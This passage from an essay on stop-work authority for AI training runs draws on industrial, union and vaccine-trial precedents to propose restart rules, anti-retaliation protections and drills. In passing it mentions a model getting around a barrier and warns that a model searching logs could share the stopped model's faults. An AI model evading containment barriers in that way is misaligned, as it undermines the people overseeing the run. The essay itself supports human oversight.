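Some unions have negotiated a stricter rule. The United Steelworkers guide quotes an agreement at Chevron Phillips Chemical under which stopped work can't resume until the company has discussed the safety issues with the people affected and they have reached a consensus. This makes sense for a small crew who understand the job and would suffer if it went wrong. To reach a consensus, they would also have to share what they know, which is one of the remedies for the unilateralist's curse.

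Requiring consensus to restart work recreates the unilateralist's curse in larger groups, because any one person can block the restart. If each person independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one will do so 41% of the time in a group of five and more than 99% of the time in a group of 50. It is also hard to say who counts as affected by a training run, since most of the people a dangerous model could harm have no connection to the company.

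A 2021 agreement at Delaware City Refining gives workers a say without requiring everyone to agree. An employee who stops a job tells their supervisor and a union steward. If they can't resolve the problem, the department manager and the local union's president assess it together and report to the refinery manager. The agreement doesn't specify what happens if the president and department manager disagree.

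Under the union's contract with the steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs, if the company doesn't accept that a job is unsafe, the union can take the dispute straight to an arbitrator, and the employee stays off the job in the meantime. If the arbitrator finds a danger, they order the company to correct it before the employee returns. An AI developer would struggle to find an arbitrator who could judge a training run, though a resident evaluator from an organisation such as METR might be able to judge one.

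Even the United Steelworkers are cautious about letting one worker stop a large operation. Their suggested procedure lets an individual stop a job or task directly, but tells someone worried about a whole operation to recommend a stop to a supervisor. Their model contract, however, also lets each employee stop an operation or process. A developer should avoid this inconsistency, because an employee who finds two different rules will probably follow the one that is less risky for them.

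Covid-19 vaccine trials offer another approach. According to O'Brien and colleagues, either the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial after a participant fell ill. The board then investigated and recommended whether to restart, stay stopped or restart slowly with more tests, and regulators reviewed its advice. This could be slow. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial. But a slow restart would suit AI well. For example, a run might resume without internet access while staff find out how the model got around a barrier.

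The board in Hastings-Woodhouse's protocol would consist of technical experts with legal powers from Congress. She warns that publishing extensively on machine learning doesn't qualify someone to judge catastrophic risks. Company boards are different. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), trustees with no financial interest in the company generally elect most of its directors, but its chief executive and president also sit on the board. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Such a board could reasonably decide whether to abandon a training run, but it shouldn't have to meet every time an engineer finds a missing monitor.

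If a stop lasts longer than a few hours, none of the people involved should decide alone whether to restart. The person who called the stop may well be the most worried person in the company, the person in charge of the run has a deadline to meet, and the chief executive has to answer to investors for the delay. A developer might use an AI model to search the logs, but shouldn't let it decide on the restart, since it could be a copy of the stopped model or have the same faults.

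A developer could combine these rules by making the group larger as the stop gets longer:

| Length of stop | What keeps the run stopped | Who can restart it | Cost by the end, at $300,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to an hour | One holder's decision | Two reviewers who agree | $300,000 |
| Up to a day | An objection from either reviewer | Both reviewers | $7.2 million |
| Up to a week | No majority for restarting | A majority of a panel of five | $50.4 million |
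| Longer than a week | No adequate safety case | The board, with expert advice | $101 million after two weeks |

One reviewer would be a safety specialist who doesn't work on the run, and the other would be a staff representative. At every stage, the run would stay stopped if nobody answered. Under these rules, the five mistaken stops would cost $8.4 million a year if four ended within an hour and one lasted a full day. An hour is long enough to check whether a monitor is working but probably too short to work out why a model is behaving strangely, which is why the later stages matter.

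These limits would also contain most sabotage, because someone who lies about a danger could stop a run for only an hour, the same as someone who is mistaken. A saboteur could still halt a run for a day by calling 24 one-hour stops in a row, so a holder should need new evidence or a second holder's support to stop a run again on the same grounds.

Managers could misuse the power too, for example by claiming that an evaluation is unsafe and stopping it because they expect a bad result. Anyone should be able to stop a dangerous test, but the developer should postpone any decision that depends on the result until someone has completed the test safely. If the developer suspects that someone stopped work in bad faith, it should investigate that separately from deciding whether to restart, because even a saboteur may be right that a monitor is missing.

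## How to protect people who stop work and test that the power is real

A developer that investigates whether stops were called in bad faith could use those investigations to punish people who stopped work honestly. The US offshore rule is meant to prevent such punishment by letting workers stop a job "without fear of reprisal". But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found in its 2016 report on the Deepwater Horizon that the rule does little to protect a worker whose employer retaliates anyway.

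### What the offshore rule leaves out

Companies must promise that nobody will suffer for stopping a job, but the rule gives a dismissed worker no specific way to seek redress. BP and Transocean had similar programmes before the blowout, and those also lacked adequate protection. A bill to protect offshore whistleblowers was introduced in Congress in 2010 but lapsed, and its supporters tried again in 2011 and 2015. Environmental laws such as the Clean Air Act might give some offshore workers limited help. Miners have much stronger protection, because federal law bars employers from dismissing them over a safety complaint and lets them seek a legal remedy.

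The Board also worried that a company could blame its workers after an accident for failing to stop the job, because the rule makes stopping dangerous work a "responsibility". The Board thought this might encourage people to ignore hazards, since nobody can blame them for not acting on something they never noticed. Eric Bertolet, the contractors' safety manager who distrusts frequent stops, told Safety+Health that the power can be "an inappropriate shift of responsibility", because employers shouldn't provide unsafe work in the first place.

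An open register of safety checks would make it easy for an AI developer to shift blame, because managers could ask why nobody had noticed a blank entry. The policy should prohibit such blame and state that most people who can stop work have no duty to do so. The exceptions are duty engineers and reviewers, whose job includes responding to alerts, and the policy should specify what it expects of them.

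The Board also objected that workers can't appeal to the regulator when management wants to restart a job the workers think is still dangerous. In Britain, if two or more safety representatives believe a risk is imminent, the installation's manager must report it to a government inspector, and the regulator can prohibit the work until the company fixes the problem. In Australia, representatives or supervisors who disagree can ask the regulator to inspect, and work resumes only if the inspection finds it safe. The Board didn't expect people to need such appeals often, but thought the option gave both sides a strong reason to settle.

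### The withdrawn recommendation

In April 2016 the Board recommended that BSEE, the offshore regulator, provide for elected safety representatives who could order a stop and ask BSEE to intervene in a dispute. It also recommended a process for workers to seek redress for retaliation, including in "situations where stop work authority is used".

BSEE replied in March 2017 that it didn't believe it had the legal authority. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, BSEE argued that the Department of Labor usually deals with retaliation, that the Coast Guard also has authority over offshore safety, and that existing rules already resembled parts of the recommendation. The Board agreed. It still considered whistleblower protection vital but decided it had probably sent the recommendation to the wrong agency, and in November 2017 it voted 3–1 to withdraw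 the recommendation.

The dissenting member, Rick Engler (2017), argued in *Position Statement on CSB Notation Item 2018-02* that BSEE's parent department has broad authority over offshore safety. He said that if the department did lack some power, the Board could add a sentence telling it to ask Congress, as three other recommendations from the same investigation already did. Barab (2017), a former deputy head of the federal workplace safety agency, pointed out in *CSB withdraws Deepwater Horizon worker participation recommendations* that BSEE had called its lack of authority only "likely" and had supplied no legal analysis. He accepted that Congress could provide stronger remedies than BSEE.

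Engler's extra sentence seems better than withdrawal. BSEE may well have been unable to give workers a right to sue, but it had already required companies to promise no reprisals, so it could presumably have made that promise more specific.

The evidence of actual retaliation is thinner than the dissent suggests. Engler relies on the Black Elk explosion, where several workers told investigators they feared being sent home if they kept complaining. Just before the welding, one worker asked the others whether they smelled gas, and the investigators found no evidence that anyone answered. The case shows that workers feared retaliation rather than that anyone was dismissed, though fear is enough to keep people quiet. Engler also cites a union survey of 700 North Sea workers, in which 38.5% said they had been unable to report an incident for fear of victimisation. Discontented workers may have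 been more likely to answer, but many of them presumably had the elected representatives and access to a regulator that the Board wanted for Americans, so legal protection evidently doesn't remove the fear by itself.

### What the law protects at an AI developer

Laws for AI staff have a different gap, because they protect people who report a danger but may not protect people who halt the work. For example, California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, bars a developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" for disclosing certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people at the company with the authority to deal with them (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The term covers an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

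Someone who runs evaluations for dangerous capabilities probably qualifies as a covered employee under SB 53, but the infrastructure engineer who finds a blank entry in the register might not, and contractors appear to be excluded. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The reported danger must also pose a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Covered employees can also report breaches of SB 53 itself, and California's general whistleblower law still applies to other employees who do so.

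SB 53 gives fairly strong protection to the people it covers. Once an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

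But the law protects only "disclosing" information. An employee who stops a training run and messages a supervisor to explain why has probably made a disclosure, if the danger is serious enough. The company could still claim it fired them for interrupting expensive work, not for the message. A written policy that allows the stop would make this excuse much harder to defend.

A developer could also use SB 53 to give such a policy some legal force. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, or face a penalty of up to $1 million. If a developer wrote stop-work authority into its framework, ignoring a valid stop would break the law, and staff could report it. The developer would also have to publish any material change to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days, so it couldn't quietly drop the power. However, only the attorney general can seek the penalty, so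 employees would depend on that office to enforce it.

The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would cover more people, including former employees and independent contractors. The danger would have to be "substantial and specific" but would not need to be catastrophic. A worker who won a case would get their job back with double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. But this bill, too, would protect people for "providing information" or for taking part in an investigation.

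The bill dates from May 2025. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that in June 2026 two senators proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regularly passes. Neither version was law when they wrote in August, and the original bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027. They also note that most state laws, though not New York's, protect only reports of legal violations. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. That directive covers suppliers' staff as well as employees, but it too protects reporting rather than stopping work.

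*Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, from the Whistleblowing International Network, lists a rule that bars employers from punishing someone for refusing to take part in breaking the law. This rule comes closest to protecting people who stop work, but like the right to refuse dangerous work, it covers only their own participation, not halting the work of others. Legislators could close the gap by adopting the Chemical Safety Board's withdrawn wording, which named the use of stop-work authority as a protected activity. Until they do, people who halt work at an AI developer will depend mainly on the company's promises.

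### Shares, confidentiality and small teams

Employees of AI companies often receive part of their pay in shares that vest (become theirs to keep) over several years. Someone dismissed just before a vesting date could lose far more than their wages. Those who stay also have a reason not to delay a release that would raise the value of their shares.

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes allegations that OpenAI's agreements also required staff to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower reward. OpenAI says it has since corrected the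 agreements. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the federal bill to bar employers from using such agreements to discourage reporting. A stop-work policy should likewise state that employees may discuss a stop with a lawyer or regulator.

A caller's name is hard to keep secret on a small team. If only four people can see a test, their manager can probably guess which of them stopped it. The policy therefore has to protect people whose managers know they stopped the work.

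Retaliation is even harder to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and that she had discriminated against a male employee. She denies the discrimination, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

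A developer should therefore decide beforehand who has to prove what in a retaliation dispute. It could accept the employer's burden of proof under SB 53 for anyone who calls a stop, including contractors. For two years after the stop, someone outside the caller's management would have to approve any dismissal, demotion or poor performance rating. If the company dismissed the caller and couldn't meet the burden of proof, the caller's shares would vest as if the caller had stayed. These terms should also cover mistaken stops and the duty engineer who carries out someone else's stop.

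### What Jacob Coxon's resignation shows

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pre-training researcher, resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. After three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he didn't accuse either of faking it. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build frontier AI systems.

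Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10%, but he stayed at the company. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The two had much the same fear but made opposite choices, and neither choice stopped any particular piece of work.

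Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His warning was more credible because he no longer gained from the company's valuation, but he could no longer notice a missing monitor or question a test from the inside. His post had more than 115 million views within days. Fortune (2026) counts his departure as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from frontier developers since 2023.

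Stop-work authority probably wouldn't have kept Coxon at Anthropic. He objected to the race to build superintelligence, and no reviewer could settle that objection in an hour. If he had halted every pre-training run on those grounds, the company could fairly have called it misuse. The power would be more useful to someone who is broadly willing to stay but thinks a test planned for that night is dangerous. At present that person can report the danger and wait, persuade someone senior, or resign.

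### Finding out whether people would use it

In February 2026, a man lay trapped for more than twenty minutes on an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and no rider pressed the emergency button. The same escalator trapped a second rider in July, and this time someone used the stop within about two minutes, according to Perez. Between the two accidents, the transit authority had run a campaign reminding riders to press the emergency buttons. The comparison is rough, because news of the man's death may have helped as much as the campaign, and the first accident happened before five in the morning. Still, riders already had permission to press the button in February.

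A one-hour limit on stops makes mistaken ones too minor to justify keeping a stop line inconspicuous. A developer might still be tempted to mention the line only once, at induction, and hope that few people call it. Washington's transit authority once kept its escalator stop buttons inconspicuous for fear of pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled when an escalator caught their clothing.

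Publicity alone doesn't show whether the power works. Rosenbacke and colleagues want any company that claims somebody can say no to publish four things: the name of the person who owns the decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that people have used or tested under independent observation. If there has been no such stop, the company should say so. For a stop-work policy, the named person would be whoever is responsible for deciding whether work restarts, and a resident evaluator could observe the test.

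An unannounced drill would be the simplest test. A small team could start a decoy training run with an old, harmless model, leaving its monitor switched off and its register entry blank. The team would record when the fault became visible, when somebody called a stop, when the run halted and when a reviewer answered. The longest delay may come before anyone calls a stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that at OpenAI, about two months passed between the first signs of trouble and a proper understanding of them.

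Other drills could test the people who receive the call. A junior contractor might ask the duty engineer to halt a senior researcher's run at three in the morning, and an impostor might try the same thing without the right credentials. The engineer should halt the run for the contractor but refuse the impostor. Staff should treat every apparent danger as real even if they suspect a drill, and nobody should be penalized for missing one, or the drills will become another way to shift blame. It takes many drills to show that the power works reliably. Even if 20 in a row succeeded, the power could still be failing about one time in seven, at the 95% confidence level.

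The developer should also count real stops, but Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone needed a stop. For example, a researcher might delay a test because a colleague asked about its network. Managers could inflate this number by recording trivial changes, so an outside reviewer should read a sample of the records. Each record should also show that the challenge came before the decision, since a company can add an objection afterwards to look as if it listened.

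The most important long-term measure is what happens to the people who called stops, because seeing one of them lose a good project could deter far more employees than a poster would encourage. The company could compare callers' pay, promotions and departures with those of similar colleagues over several years. There will probably be too few callers for reliable statistics, so someone independent should also interview each one after six months and again after two years.

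A year with no stops is hard to interpret. Perhaps nothing went wrong, people settled every problem by talking, or they were afraid to stop work. An audit can help separate these explanations. Suppose it finds ten blank register entries that would have justified a stop, and nobody called one. If the chance of a stop had been 39% each time, the rate at which oil and gas workers said they stepped in, the chance of no stops would be 0.61^10, or about 0.7%. If the chance of a stop had been only 2% each time, the chance of no stops would be about 82%. No stops after ten clear opportunities is therefore strong evidence that people aren't using the power, unless they dealt with the problems in some other way. If the audit finds no opportunities, we can't tell from the absence of stops whether people would act.

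Some signs of a power that exists only on paper are visible without waiting a year:

- Staff on the night shift can't name the person who would carry out a stop.
- The grounds are so narrow that the message board OpenAI's responders found in June 2026 wouldn't have qualified.
- Every stop on record came from an executive or the head of safety.
- Managers can restart work without giving a written reason.
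- The people who review stops report to the head of the project, who can also end their contracts.
- The company adds an exception after each inconvenient stop.
- Contractors have the power in their contracts, but nobody has ever told them about it.
- Nobody knows what became of the last person who used it.
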